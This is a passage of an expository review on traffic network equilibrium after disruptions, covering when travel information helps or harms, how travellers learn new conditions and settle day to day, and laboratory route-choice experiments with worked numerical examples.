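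If the forecast still never misses an incident, it reduces the average cost only when at least 46% of its warnings are correct. The warning sign from the earlier sections easily meets this condition and would lower the average cost to 60.5 minutes. Small attributes the harm from partial information to external costs, because drivers switch to a time or route that lowers their own expected cost but delays others more.

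A perfectly accurate message can do harm too if it covers only part of what matters. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The value of partial and full pre-trip information under stochastic demand*, let both the capacity and the number of commuters vary. Costs depend on the ratio of the two. If snow halves both, the queue is the same as usual, and even full information is worth nothing. They compare no information, full information, and reports on capacity or demand alone:

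- Full information never raises costs, compared with either no information or a partial report.
- A partial report never raises costs if capacity and demand are uncorrelated.
- If they are moderately correlated, a partial report can raise costs. With a strong correlation it is nearly as good as full information, since travellers can infer the missing half.

In their analysis, capacity reports are usually more useful than demand reports. The reassuring result for full information depends on one road having a fixed free-flow time. Han, Yu and colleagues (2021) study two routes where both free-flow times and capacities vary. Wu, Wang and colleagues report that Han's team found that even full and accurate information can raise costs in that setting.

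### Incidents that strike during the peak

A crash at 8:15 does not delay drivers who passed the spot at 8:00. Fosgerau and Lindsey (2013), in *Trip-timing decisions with traffic incidents*, model this by having a randomly chosen driver block the bottleneck for a fixed time. Drivers choose when to leave without knowing whether anyone has yet caused an incident. As the morning goes on, time at home becomes less valuable to them and time at work becomes more valuable. The model uses these changing values instead of fixed penalties for being early or late.

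In one numerical example, 8,000 drivers pass a bottleneck with a capacity of 4,000 an hour. On one day in five, an incident closes the road for 30 minutes.

| Average cost per trip (euros) | Equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of incidents | 17.14 | 5.71 |
| With risk, all days | 20.78 | 8.43 |
| With risk, days without an incident | 18.16 | 5.74 |
| With risk, incident days | 31.23 | 19.21 |

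The risk of an incident makes drivers start about six minutes earlier. This costs them 1.02 euros on every day without an incident. That expense makes up just over a fifth of the total cost of incidents, and a study that measured only the delays on incident days would miss it.

Drivers who leave later face more risk. More people ahead of them could have caused an incident, and a delay hurts them more because they have less time to spare. An incident costs the first drivers about 10 euros each and the last about 35.

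In equilibrium, departures also start too early. An incident delays only the drivers behind it, so those who leave earlier are less exposed to other drivers' incidents but can delay more people with their own. Drivers consider only their own cost, so they crowd towards the start of the peak, where they impose the most risk on others. In the optimum, departures begin only about two minutes earlier than they would without incidents. A toll that varies over the morning can achieve this optimum, but it has to be higher at the start of the peak than at the end, and it leaves drivers worse off unless they benefit from the revenue.

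The cost of incidents rises almost exactly in proportion to their probability, but a 10% increase in their duration raises it by about 11%. Fosgerau and Lindsey conclude that roads with frequent major incidents should have priority. For their main results, they assume that an incident closes the road completely and that the queue lasts until after the final departure. Some of these results do not hold for minor incidents that leave the road partly open.

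### Choosing a policy instead of a route

Drivers who can reroute on the way can choose a policy instead of a full route before they leave. A policy is a rule for what to do at each junction given what they have seen, such as "take the motorway, but leave at the second exit if the sign shows a queue". The same policy can produce different routes on different days.

Gao, in *Adaptive Traffic Assignment in Stochastic Dynamic Networks*, defines a policy as a rule that picks the next junction based on the current junction, the time and the information received so far. The definition covers any level of information, from none to full. Unnikrishnan and Waller (2009), in *User Equilibrium with Recourse*, study equilibrium when drivers can adapt in this way, where "recourse" means the chance to change course after learning something. The equilibrium condition is Wardrop's applied to policies, so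 every policy in use has an expected travel time no longer than that of any other.

In this example, a network has two junctions, A and B, and 10,000 travellers. As before, x is the number of travellers on a road, in thousands.

| Road | Travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Origin to A | x |
| A to destination | 10 |
| Origin to B | 10 |
| B to destination | x |
| Link from A to B | 0 if clear, 30 if blocked |

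The link is blocked on 20% of days and takes 6 minutes on average. If drivers can't tell whether it is clear, they split evenly between the routes through A and B, and everyone takes 15 minutes. The route that uses the link would take 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 minutes on average, so no one takes it.

Suppose a single driver can see from junction A whether the link is clear. The driver heads for A, takes the link if it is clear, and otherwise stays on the road from A. The trip takes 10 minutes on four days out of five and 15 minutes on the fifth. The average is 11 minutes, four less than if the driver couldn't see the link.

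### The online information paradox

Let u thousand travellers head for junction A and the rest for B. If everyone can see the link from A, everyone's expected trip becomes longer.

1. On clear days, everyone at A takes the link, because the road from B never takes more than the 10 minutes needed on the road from A. All 10 thousand travellers then use the road from B, which takes 10 minutes.
2. On blocked days, those at A stay on the road from A, which also takes 10 minutes. Heading for A therefore takes u + 10 minutes on any day.
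3. Heading for B takes 20 minutes on clear days and 10 + (10 − u) on blocked days, an average of 20 − 0.2u.
4. The two policies are equally fast when u + 10 = 20 − 0.2u. This gives u = 8.33, and everyone averages 18.33 minutes.

The information has made every traveller's expected trip 3.33 minutes (22%) longer. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* names this effect, derives it for a specific network by comparing the equilibria without information and with recourse, and tests the prediction in a laboratory game.

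The network has the same layout as the one in Braess's paradox. Without information, drivers avoid the link because it might be blocked. Being able to see its state from A removes that risk, which in effect opens the link. Announcing the state before departure would make the average trip even longer, at 19 minutes (20 on clear days and 15 on blocked ones).

The harm comes from congestion on the shared roads, not from adapting itself. If the roads from the origin to A and from B to the destination took 5 minutes however many people used them, every traveller would keep the full 4-minute saving.

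### Acting on current or predicted delays

In the example, all traffic on a given day faces the same travel times. On a real network, queues grow and shrink while drivers are on their way. Models of this process usually treat traffic as a fluid. In *Long term behavior of dynamic equilibria in fluid queuing networks* (2021), the time to get through a road is its free-flow time plus a waiting time equal to the queue on entry divided by the road's capacity. A flow is a dynamic equilibrium if it uses only routes that are fastest given the queues travellers will meet when they reach each road.

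*Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queuing Networks* (2014) proves that a dynamic equilibrium exists and is unique, and shows how to construct it. Part of the difficulty is that queues can delay earlier traffic until it coincides with later traffic. The flow through one part of a network can then be far larger than the flow that entered at any one time.

Drivers in a dynamic equilibrium must foresee every queue. Regular commuters might learn to do this on ordinary days, but hardly anyone can after a crash. *Dynamic Flows with Adaptive Route Choice* (2018) uses a simpler rule, in which travellers at each junction take the route that is fastest given current travel times and queues. A flow in which all travellers follow this rule is called an instantaneous dynamic equilibrium.

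Drivers who choose a route by current delays can pick the slower one, because queues can change before they reach them. Suppose a bottleneck 20 minutes ahead has a 10-minute queue that grows by half a minute every minute. Based on current delays, the trip would take 30 minutes, so a driver prefers this route to a clear road that takes 35. By the time the driver reaches the bottleneck, the queue has grown to 20 minutes and the trip takes 40.

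In *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2021), each traveller uses a predictor to estimate the queue on every road at every future moment, based for instance on past data or on queues seen along the way. Predictors can range from perfect foresight to assuming that queues will stay as they are now. The paper gives conditions on the predictors under which an equilibrium exists. The proof shows that any equilibrium up to some moment can be extended a little further, and so can be continued indefinitely.

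Even when an equilibrium exists, traffic can fail to settle down, because flows can cycle forever when drivers act on current queues. Travellers' predictions can also be wrong in equilibrium, since equilibrium only requires that travellers act on them.

A published forecast can also become wrong because drivers react to it. *Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem* defines guidance as consistent if drivers experience the forecast conditions after reacting to it. In the two-road example, an operator who saw an incident and reported current travel times would announce 37.8 minutes on the motorway and 21.1 on the side road. If everyone then took the side road, it would take 35 minutes and the motorway 10. The only consistent forecast is 26.67 minutes on both roads, which is the Wardrop equilibrium for that state.

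Some forecast errors do more harm than others. Suppose everyone knows about the incident but uses the wrong value for the motorway's slope, which is actually 4.

| Forecast slope | Motorway (thousands) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.00 | 27.50 |
| 4 (correct) | 4.17 | 26.67 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 26.58 |

Understating the incident adds 50 seconds per trip, while overstating it by the same amount saves 5 seconds, because the motorway carries too much traffic in the ordinary equilibrium. For the morning commute, Wu, Wang and colleagues cite a similar finding that inaccurate information can be better than accurate information if commuters follow it. In the bottleneck example, though, false alarms made travellers worse off, so exaggerating every disruption would be risky.

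### Cancelled trips and other ways to travel

A traveller who can take a train has one more route. If the train's cost does not depend on the number of passengers, it affects the equilibrium in the same way as a road that never gets congested. Staying at home works the same way, and its cost is the value of the missed trip.

Suppose commuters at the bottleneck can also take a train, whose cost is equivalent to 60 minutes of queueing. The expected cost of driving is proportional to the number of drivers, so people switch to the train until the expected cost of driving is also equivalent to 60 minutes of queueing.

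- Without information, 830 people take the train every day, and everyone's expected cost is 60 minutes.
- With full information, nobody takes the train on normal days, when driving costs 48 minutes. During incidents, 3,750 people take it, which brings the cost of driving down from 96 minutes to 60. The average over all days is 50.4.

Information saves 9.6 minutes per trip when travellers can choose not to drive, up from 7.9 when everyone has to drive. *Bottleneck congestion with stochastic capacity and modal split* analyses a similar choice between public transport and a road with random capacity. Commuters choose a departure time and a mode based on mean cost, and the random capacity changes both choices.

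Optional trips can also reduce the time that information saves. In the two-road example, suppose another thousand people would drive if they expected the trip to take less than 20 minutes. Without information, the expected time is more than 21 minutes, so they stay at home. With full information, they travel on normal days, when the trip takes 19 minutes even with them on the road. Their trips raise the original travellers' average from 20.00 to 20.53 minutes, which cancels almost half of the time saved by information.

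In *Information and Usage of Congestible Facilities Under Free Access*, Arnott studies people who decide whether and when to use a facility when capacity and demand are random. Expected welfare is higher with perfect information than with none, but imperfect information can reduce it by leading more people to arrive at the same time. The result for perfect information may not hold for every pattern of demand. Wu, Wang and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey in which information could lower welfare when each 1% rise in the cost of a trip reduced the number of trips by a fixed percentage.

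## How do travellers learn the new conditions and settle into a new equilibrium?

After a bridge collapse or the start of long road works, the network stays in its new state for months. Travellers may have to learn what has changed, for instance how much slower a damaged road has become. Even when they know, they have to adjust to one another, because nobody coordinates the thousands of separate choices that produce an equilibrium flow. Most models treat these two problems separately. In models of learning, traffic reaches equilibrium every day, but beliefs about the roads may be wrong. Models of day-to-day adjustment describe traffic that has not yet reached equilibrium, with travellers who see the current travel times.

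### Learning a state that lasts

Wu and Amin (2019), in *Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games*, model travellers who rely on a public information system after a disruption. The network state is unknown but does not change. Each day has four steps:

1. The system publishes the probability of each possible state.
2. Travellers minimise that day's expected travel time and ignore what their trips might teach others. The result is the Wardrop equilibrium for the published probabilities.
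3. The system observes the flow on every road and the travel time on each road that somebody used. An observed time is the true time at that flow plus normally distributed noise.
4. The system updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, ready for the next day.

Suppose a storm may have damaged the motorway in the two-road example, raising its slope from 1 to 4 until it is repaired months later. Travellers initially put the probability of damage at 20%, so 6.94 thousand take the motorway on the first day. The trip should take 16.9 minutes if the road is undamaged and 37.8 if it is damaged. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the system records a time of 20 minutes, that time is 4.6 times as likely on an undamaged road as on a damaged one. The probability of damage falls to about 5%, and 7.93 thousand take the motorway the next day.

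Wu and Amin prove that beliefs and flows converge with probability one. Tomorrow's belief, averaged over everything the system might observe, equals today's, and a bounded sequence with this property must converge. Flows depend continuously on beliefs, so they converge too. Repeated observations then rule out every state that implies the wrong travel time on a road still in use.

At the resting point, travellers therefore know the true travel times on all the roads they use. They may be wrong about the others.

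### When learning stops too early

Now suppose travellers think there is a 50% chance that the storm has instead forced a detour that adds 60 minutes to the motorway trip. They then expect even an empty motorway to take 40 minutes. The side road takes 35 minutes with all 10,000 travellers on it, so everyone uses it and nobody finds out whether the detour exists. If the motorway is clear, everyone travels for 35 minutes a day on a trip that would take 18.33 minutes if they knew. The same happens whenever travellers initially put the probability of a detour at 42% or more.

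Random noise can also leave travellers stuck with a wrong belief. In an example from Wu and Amin, everyone uses one road and then chooses between two parallel ones. None of the three is damaged, and travellers who knew this would split evenly, at an average cost of 11.5. If they think there is at least a 20% chance that a particular one of the parallel roads is damaged, they all avoid it, and the average cost is 12. In one simulation, the initial belief gave a 90% probability to the true condition, but noise made the first observed travel time on that road very high. Because the noise could not be distinguished from damage, travellers stopped using the road, and no further evidence arrived to correct the mistake.

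Learning always leads to the full-information flow if any of these conditions holds:

- Every wrong state predicts a wrong travel time on some road in use, whatever the flow.
- The state does not affect travel times on empty roads.
- Travellers who knew the state would use every road in every state.

A loss of capacity satisfies the second condition, so in the two-road example some people always use the motorway and its true state becomes known. A possible 10-minute detour satisfies the third condition, because some informed travellers would still accept it. A false belief can persist only if the delay is long enough to empty the motorway.

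On series-parallel networks, travellers at a resting point never have a lower average travel time than they would with full information. On other networks, a false belief can reduce average travel time, as it does on Braess's network when everyone wrongly believes that the middle link is blocked.

Wu and Amin suggest putting sensors on unused roads, sending out probe vehicles or paying some travellers to explore. For the possible detour, a single report from the motorway would be enough.

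### Busy days can restore learning

Crowding can make travellers explore without any payment. In the detour example, suppose cancelled trains put 13,000 people on the roads one morning. The side road would take 41 minutes if they all used it, so about 330 of them try the motorway. If they find it clear, the false belief disappears. Crowding would lead some travellers to try the motorway on any day with more than 12,500 people on the roads.

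Macault, Scarsini and Tomala (2020), in *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games*, study learning when demand varies randomly from day to day and travellers observe the exact travel times on the roads that are used. In one of their examples, the travel time in minutes on each of two roads equals its flow, except that the second road has an extra fixed delay of *a* minutes with probability 1/2. Nobody tries the second road while demand is below *a*/2, so if demand is constant at *a*/4, travellers never learn whether the delay exists. If demand is exponentially distributed with the same mean, it exceeds *a*/2 on 13.5% of days, and travellers find out after about a week on average.

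Macault and colleagues distinguish two kinds of success:

- **Strong learning:** travellers identify the true state.
- **Weak learning:** traffic flows as it would if they knew the state, whether or not they do.

An example on Braess's network shows the difference between weak learning and learning the state. The congestible roads now take as many minutes as their flow, and the link takes either almost no time or about 10 minutes, with equal probability. Uninformed travellers never use the link, because they expect it to take five minutes on average and using it would also put them on both congestible roads. If demand is always at least 20 units, they would avoid the link even if they knew it was fast. Weak learning therefore holds from the start, although nobody ever learns the state. If demand is often below two units, informed travellers would use a fast link on quiet days, so even weak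 learning fails.

Busy days don't help in that example, because more traffic makes the link less attractive. On series-parallel networks, the equilibrium flow on a road never falls when demand rises. Macault and colleagues prove that weak learning occurs on these networks if travel times grow without limit as roads fill and demand sometimes comes arbitrarily close to the network's capacity. Strong learning also requires that demand can take values throughout the range below capacity, because two states may differ only at particular flows. On any network that is not series-parallel, some travel-time functions prevent even weak learning, whatever the pattern of demand.

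### Drivers explore too little, and sometimes too much

A road's condition may also keep changing, so old observations lose their value. *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2025) models drivers who arrive one at a time and choose between a safe road and one or more hazardous ones. A hazardous road alternates between a good state, in which its delay shrinks from one period to the next, and a bad state, in which the delay persists or grows. Each driver adds to the delay on the chosen road and reports any hazard to a platform, which updates its estimates and shares them.

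Drivers choose the road with the shortest expected time, which Li and Duan call myopic routing and attribute to users of Waze and Google Maps. Compared with the social optimum, drivers use a hazardous road too little when it is probably in a bad state, because later drivers would gain most of the benefit from discovering that it had improved. They use it too much when it is probably in a good state, because they ignore the congestion they leave behind. In one numerical example, drivers switch from overusing the road to underusing it when the probability of the bad state rises past 45%.

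Li and Duan prove that the worst-case ratio of total cost under myopic routing to the optimum is at least

1 / (1 − ρ^(1/λ)),

where λ is the probability that a driver arrives in a given period and ρ is the discount factor, the weight on a cost that occurs one period later. If a driver arrives every period, the bound is 20 for ρ = 0.95 and 100 for ρ = 0.99. It grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

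The example behind the bound has one safe and one hazardous road that look equally slow. Myopic drivers always take the safe road and face the same delay every period. A planner would send one driver to the hazardous road, discover that it clears completely, and send everyone else there with almost no delay. The full delay then occurs only once, so the myopic drivers' total discounted delay is 1/(1 − ρ) times the planner's when someone arrives every period.

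This result depends on drivers arriving one at a time. Li and Duan point out that when many arrive together, they tend to spread over several roads anyway, so myopic and optimal routing differ little. The bound therefore matters more for lightly used alternative roads than for a busy rush hour.

If the platform hides all information, the worst-case ratio is infinite, because drivers who know only the long-run averages may enter a hazardous road on a day when it has an enormous queue and the safe road is empty. Li and Duan propose selective disclosure instead. The platform always recommends the socially optimal road, but reveals current travel times only if an uninformed driver would choose a hazardous road when the safe one is better for society. This keeps the ratio at or below 2.

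They tested the rule in simulations of trips from Shanghai Station to Shanghai Tower, using traffic data recorded on eight road segments every two minutes for three hours. Travel costs were at most 20% above the optimum under selective disclosure, over 100% above it under myopic routing, and over 180% above it when all information was hidden. Because the model generated the drivers' responses, the simulations do not show whether real drivers would follow the recommendations.

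Drivers who check a second app could also undo the effect of hiding information. Li and Duan's bound for this case stays at 2 if at least half of drivers rely on the platform alone, but it can rise to 5 if only a fifth do.

### Adjusting from one day to the next

Once the new travel times are visible, traffic still needs time to reach equilibrium. He, Guo and Liu (2010), in *A Link-Based Day-to-Day Traffic Assignment Model*, describe this process with the rule

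x(t + 1) = x(t) + α[y(t) − x(t)].

Here x(t) is the flow on day t, y(t) is a target flow, and α is the step size, the share of the distance to the target that traffic covers in a day. The target minimises a weighted sum of total travel time, calculated at today's travel times (weight w), and distance from today's flow, which represents inertia (weight 1 − w). If a road's travel time is an affine function of its flow with slope b, changing that flow by d adds bd²/2 to the distance. He and colleagues prove that flows stay the same from day to day under this rule exactly when they are in Wardrop equilibrium.

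Suppose everyone knows that the motorway's slope has risen from 1 to 4 for several months. The motorway flow has to fall from 8.33 thousand to 4.17 thousand. Let g be the difference between the flow on a given day and 4.17 thousand.

1. The slopes of the two roads sum to 6, so the motorway is 6g minutes slower than the side road.
2. Moving d thousand travellers to the side road lowers the weighted sum by 6gdw and raises it by 3d²(1 − w). The best choice is d = gw/(1 − w).
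3. Traffic covers a share α of that move. The next day's distance is therefore g(1 − r), where r = αw/(1 − w).

Traffic approaches the equilibrium smoothly if r is below 1. It overshoots but still settles if r is between 1 and 2, and never settles if r is above 2. The table shows the motorway flow in thousands for a step size of 1.

| Weight on travel time (w) | r | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
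|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 8.33 | 6.25 | 5.21 | 4.69 | 4.43 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 8.33 | 2.08 | 5.21 | 3.65 | 4.43 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 8.33 | 0 | 9.72 | 0 | 9.72 |

In the last row, everyone reacts to yesterday's jam and creates a new one on the other road. The average trip over each two-day cycle takes 41.5 minutes, compared with 26.67 in equilibrium and 39.2 if nobody had ever changed road.

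He and colleagues found the same pattern when they halved the capacity of one road in a simulated grid of 12 roads. The swings grew as they raised either the step size or the weight on travel time, and traffic fluctuated more on roads near the damage than on distant ones. With a full step, the highest weight they plotted was 0.65, just below the limit of 2/3 in the two-road example.

The rule works with flows on roads because rules based on routes can give strange predictions. Under a rule Smith proposed in 1984, travellers leave slower routes for faster ones in proportion to the difference in travel time. Suppose two pairs of parallel roads lie end to end and a road in the second pair loses capacity. Nobody has a reason to change roads in the first pair. But under Smith's rule all routes that avoid the damaged road are equally attractive, so some travellers switch roads in both pairs. The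 predicted flows also depend on how many people initially take each route, which traffic counts on individual roads often do not determine.

### Predicting a disruption before experiencing it

Day-to-day models usually assume that travellers judge routes by their experience on previous days. He (2010), in *Modeling the traffic flow evolution process after a network disruption*, argues that this assumption fails after a sudden event such as the 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis. Travellers' past experience may be of little use for judging roads that now carry the diverted traffic, so they must guess where congestion will appear.

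In He and Liu's prediction–correction model, set out in *Modeling the day-to-day traffic evolution process after an unexpected network disruption* (2012), travellers start with a predicted flow pattern for the changed network. They correct their predictions as they gain experience, and the influence of the initial prediction fades. Under mild assumptions, traffic reaches the Wardrop equilibrium from any starting point, so a poor initial prediction affects the transition but not the final flow.

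In the two-road example, travellers who relied only on experience would return to the motorway on the first morning after the damage, expecting the trip to take 18.33 minutes, but it would take 43.3. If they expected the slope to be 7 instead of the true 4, only 2.78 thousand would take the motorway. Their trip would take 21.1 minutes and the side road 29.4, so some travellers would switch back to the motorway over the following days. A traffic authority that saw only the first few days might greatly overestimate the extra capacity the side road would need in the long run.

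He and Liu calibrated their model with traffic data from after the bridge collapse. Kalpana, Kato and Sano (2025), in *An Alternative Framework to Capture the Day-To-Day Traffic Flow Evolution*, have since proposed different rules for how travellers update their perceptions after an unexpected disruption.

### Why traffic may not return to its old pattern

If the equilibrium is unique and traffic always converges to it, reopening a closed road must restore the old flows. A closure can therefore have a lasting effect only if traffic can settle into more than one pattern. In *Bounded Rationality and Irreversible Network Change*, Guo and Liu (2011) allow for this by assuming that travellers, like those of Massicot and Langbort, accept any route within some margin of the fastest. Each day, traffic moves part of the way towards the nearest flow that uses only routes acceptable at that day's travel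 times.

Suppose travellers in the two-road example ignore travel-time differences of up to 2.5 minutes, and the traffic split between the roads moves 10% of the way to its target each day.

1. Before the damage, 8.33 thousand take the motorway and both roads take equally long.
2. The motorway's slope rises to 4. Its flow falls by 10% a day and stops after six days at 4.43 thousand, when the motorway is only 1.6 minutes slower than the side road.
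3. Months later, repairs restore the original slope. The side road is now much slower, and its flow falls by 10% a day.
4. After eight days, 7.60 thousand travellers are on the motorway. It is 2.2 minutes faster than the side road, too little to attract anyone else.

About 730 travellers never return to the motorway. It carried too much traffic in the original equilibrium, so their reluctance to switch back happens to make the average trip 12 seconds shorter than it was then.

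In Guo and Liu's example, 50 units of traffic use three parallel roads, and travellers accept differences in travel time of up to 10 minutes. A lane on the first road closes for 20 days. After it reopens, the flow on that road settles at 26.9 units, down from 31 before the closure, while the flow on the second road rises by almost half. Total travel time ends up 0.3% higher. A temporary closure can permanently shift traffic for better or worse, and Guo and Liu suggest that planners could use one deliberately.

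A wider margin also makes traffic settle more easily, because more flows count as acceptable. In the three-road example with a step size of 0.5, traffic kept fluctuating after the lane closure when the margin was 15% of the shortest travel time, but settled when it was 30%, which Guo and Liu consider unrealistically wide.

When applied to the Minneapolis road network with a margin of 10%, the model predicted that morning traffic on the replacement bridge would be 29% below its old level. The measured fall was 22%. The margin was assumed rather than estimated from drivers' behaviour, so the rough match does not establish that indifference to small savings caused the fall.

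Wu and Amin's model of incomplete learning does not explain this case well. Thousands of people used the new bridge every morning, so a public information system would soon have had enough data to establish how long it took to cross. Only drivers who neither tried the bridge nor heard from those who did could have kept a false belief about the crossing time.

### Travellers who learn at different speeds

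Travellers who learn only from their own trips may adjust at very different rates. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated this on a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro. They studied new lines rather than incidents, but their travellers also have to find out which routes have become better.

The simulation has 200 agents, half starting in the west of the city and half in the east, all bound for the central station. Each agent keeps an estimate of how good each route is. After a trip, it moves its estimate for the chosen route towards the latest experience by a fraction called the learning rate. Agents usually choose the route with the best estimate. They sometimes try one at random, but less often as time passes. Michailidis and colleagues kept the average learning rate at 0.2 and varied the ratio of the western agents'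 rate to the eastern agents' rate from 5:1 to 1:5. Each run had 10,000 rounds, and they repeated every experiment 40 times.

They compared three phases of the network. Phase A is the metro before the North–South line opened in 2018, when western agents had only one route. Phase B includes that line. Phase C adds a hypothetical connection from the west to Amstel station. The cost of a trip is the scheduled travel time plus an allowance for crowding. Without learning, the equilibrium totals and the reported gaps between the two groups imply these averages:

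| Phase | West | East | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: before the North–South line | 62.0 | 35.0 | 48.5 |
| B: with the North–South line | 43.6 | 29.9 | 36.7 |
| C: with the West–Amstel connection | 35.5 | 31.0 | 33.2 |

In equilibrium, the North–South line helps both groups. The second expansion helps the west but slightly harms the east, because more western agents share the tracks through Amstel. All three equilibria are also system optima, so any extra cost in the simulations comes from learning.

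When everyone learned at the same rate, total cost started well above the optimum and eventually fell to it. With unequal rates, total cost still reached the optimum in phases A and B, but this took thousands of rounds for the most extreme ratios. The faster learners' advantage faded in phase A but could last in phase B. If the east learned faster in phase B, western agents ended up with higher costs than predicted at equilibrium, even though total cost was at its minimum. In phase C, some combinations of learning rates left total cost permanently above the optimum, and slower learners often bore more of it.

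These delays can't be converted directly into days. If one round were a working day, 10,000 rounds would take about 40 years. Zhu, Levinson and colleagues report in *The traffic and behavioral effects of the I-35W Mississippi River bridge collapse* that traffic in Minneapolis settled within several weeks of the collapse. The agents learn only by riding, whereas real travellers can also read about a new line or ask a colleague.

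The link between learning speed and wealth is an assumption too. Michailidis and colleagues base it on research finding that people with more resources explore more and tolerate more risk, but they did not measure how fast Amsterdam's commuters learn. They recommend giving slower groups targeted information and opening new lines in stages. By the same reasoning, it would be better to tell people directly about the best detours after a disruption, since those who have to find them by trial and error are worse off while they search.

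## Do real travellers behave as these equilibria predict?

In laboratory games, the average number of people on each road comes close to the equilibrium, but individuals keep changing roads. After real disruptions, traffic can take weeks to adjust, and some travellers never go back to their old routes.

Observed traffic can differ from a prediction for two reasons. Travellers may not have reached an equilibrium, because they hold wrong beliefs about the roads or are still reacting to one another. Or they may be in equilibrium but care about something besides expected travel time, such as reliability or safety, so the model's cost function is wrong. Laboratory games help separate these reasons, because the experimenter sets the cost of each trip and pays participants accordingly.

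### Eighteen people, two roads and 200 rounds

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, ran 12 sessions in Bonn, in each of which 18 participants chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2m units of time on the main road and 12 + 3s on the side road, where m and s are the numbers of participants on each. Participants earned 40 points minus their travel time in each round. Someone who always earned the equilibrium payoff would have taken home 43 German marks after about an hour and a half.

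Participants knew that the main road was faster if both roads carried the same number of people, but they knew nothing else about the travel-time formulas. After each round, participants in six sessions saw their own travel time, and those in the other six saw the times on both roads.

In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road, 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. The average number on the side road was 5.98 in the sessions with less feedback and 6.06 in those with more. Participants did not need a shared prior or knowledge of how travel times depend on traffic to produce the equilibrium flow on average.

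The participants did not settle into that equilibrium, however. The number of people on the side road fluctuated until the end of every session, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9. On average, four or five of the 18 participants changed roads each round. The game has 18,564 equilibria in which nobody randomises, one for each possible set of six people on the side road, and participants had no way to agree on one.

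Random choice does not explain the results either. In the game's symmetric mixed equilibrium, everyone takes the main road with probability 0.68 in each round. On average, nearly eight people would change road between rounds, 72% more than in the experiment, and the side road would carry fewer people than it did. Selten and colleagues conclude that fluctuations around an equilibrium in which nobody randomises describe the data much better.

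Average travel times may differ from the equilibrium even when average flows match it. With these formulas, fluctuations with standard deviation σ around the equilibrium add 5σ²/18 units to the average trip. More feedback reduced this addition only slightly, from about 0.9 units to 0.8, or roughly 3% of the trip in both cases.

The small groups exaggerate this problem, because the independent choices of thousands of drivers largely cancel out. Flows on a real road can therefore stay steady even if individual drivers constantly switch, provided that they do not all react to the same news in the same way.

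Selten and colleagues classify 44% of their Bonn participants as direct responders, who tended to change road after a bad result, and 14% as contrary responders, who tended to change after a good one, perhaps because they expected others to crowd onto the road that had just been fast. The other 42% fitted neither pattern clearly. People who changed road more often earned less, and since changing was free, they must have tended to pick the slower road.

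### When the same weather slows both roads

Snow usually slows every road at once. Suppose it falls on 20% of days and multiplies the slopes of both roads in the two-road example by four. Without information, the average trip takes 22.33 minutes. If everyone knows about the snow, the trip takes 18.33 minutes on normal days and 38.33 in snow, so the average is still 22.33.

With steeper travel-time curves, announcing the snow lengthens the average trip. If the motorway takes 10 + x²/10 minutes and the side road 15 + y²/5 on clear days, and snow makes both congestion delays four times as large, the average rises from 17.86 to 17.99 minutes. On clear days, informed travellers crowd onto the motorway because it is faster when empty, and this adds more time than they save when it snows.

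Lindsey, Daniel and colleagues (2014), in the theoretical part of *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, study when such losses occur. Their model predicts that information raises expected costs if three conditions hold together:

- One road is faster than the other when both are empty.
- Travel costs are convex in traffic.
- The capacities of the two roads rise and fall together.

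Rapoport, Gisches and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction in the experimental part of the same two-part study. Participants chose between two congestible routes, each of which could be in good or bad condition. They played 80 rounds without information and 80 rounds in which they learned the conditions before choosing. The researchers found that information raised costs as predicted. According to the summary in *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, it lowered costs when conditions on the two routes were uncorrelated.

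The messages revealed the state, so participants did not have to use Bayes' rule. The experiment therefore tests whether people respond to public news, and to each other's responses, as the equilibrium predicts. On average they did, even though the prediction was counterintuitive. As in Bonn, participants who changed route more often earned less.

In another experiment, Knorr, Chmura and colleagues had participants choose between a toll road and a free road for 50 rounds per treatment. Giving everyone information did not significantly benefit any individual.

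### Testing the online information paradox

*An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tests the more surprising case, in which drivers lose time because they can see partway through a trip whether a link is blocked. The network again has two outer routes and a link between them. The link costs 1 unit in normal rounds and 20 during an incident, which occurs in 4 of every 20 rounds.

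The experiment had 144 participants in 12 groups of 12. Each group played 20 rounds without information and 20 in which those who reached the junction saw the state of the link. Half the groups played the rounds with information first. Participants started each round with 45 units and lost the cost of their trip. The researchers paid them for one random round from each treatment, at 0.25 Australian dollars per unit, plus a fee of 5 dollars.

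| Average number of people | No information: predicted | No information: observed | Informed, normal: predicted | Informed, normal: observed | Informed, incident: predicted | Informed, incident: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer route that avoids the junction | 6 | 5.08 | 4 | 4.29 | 4 | 4.29 |
| Route over the link | 0 | 1.79 | 5 | 4.83 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Outer route through the junction | 6 | 5.13 | 3 | 2.89 | 8 | 7.56 |

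With information, every average rounds to the predicted number. Without it, nearly two people in 12 risked the link, although that route cost them 18.6 units on average, compared with about 16.9 for the outer routes. These trips raised the total cost without information to 210.6 units, well above the predicted 192. Information increased the total to 219.2, so the paradox appeared, but at about a third of its predicted size. The total was higher with information in 11 of the 12 groups.

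People who enjoy gambling might choose the link even if they knew its average cost, in which case the cost function would be wrong. The later rounds suggest learning instead, because the average total in the last three rounds without information was 194.8, close to the equilibrium, and a taste for gambling would probably not have faded so quickly. However, three rounds are a small sample.

The experiment measures route flows and total costs, but does not analyse how often individuals switched routes. There are 924 ways to divide 12 people equally between the outer routes, so participants faced the same coordination problem as in Bonn.

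Information also reduced the standard deviation of total costs from 24.9 to 15.5 units. During incidents, it generally lowered the average cost. Someone who dislikes unreliable trips might therefore welcome this information even though it makes the average trip longer.

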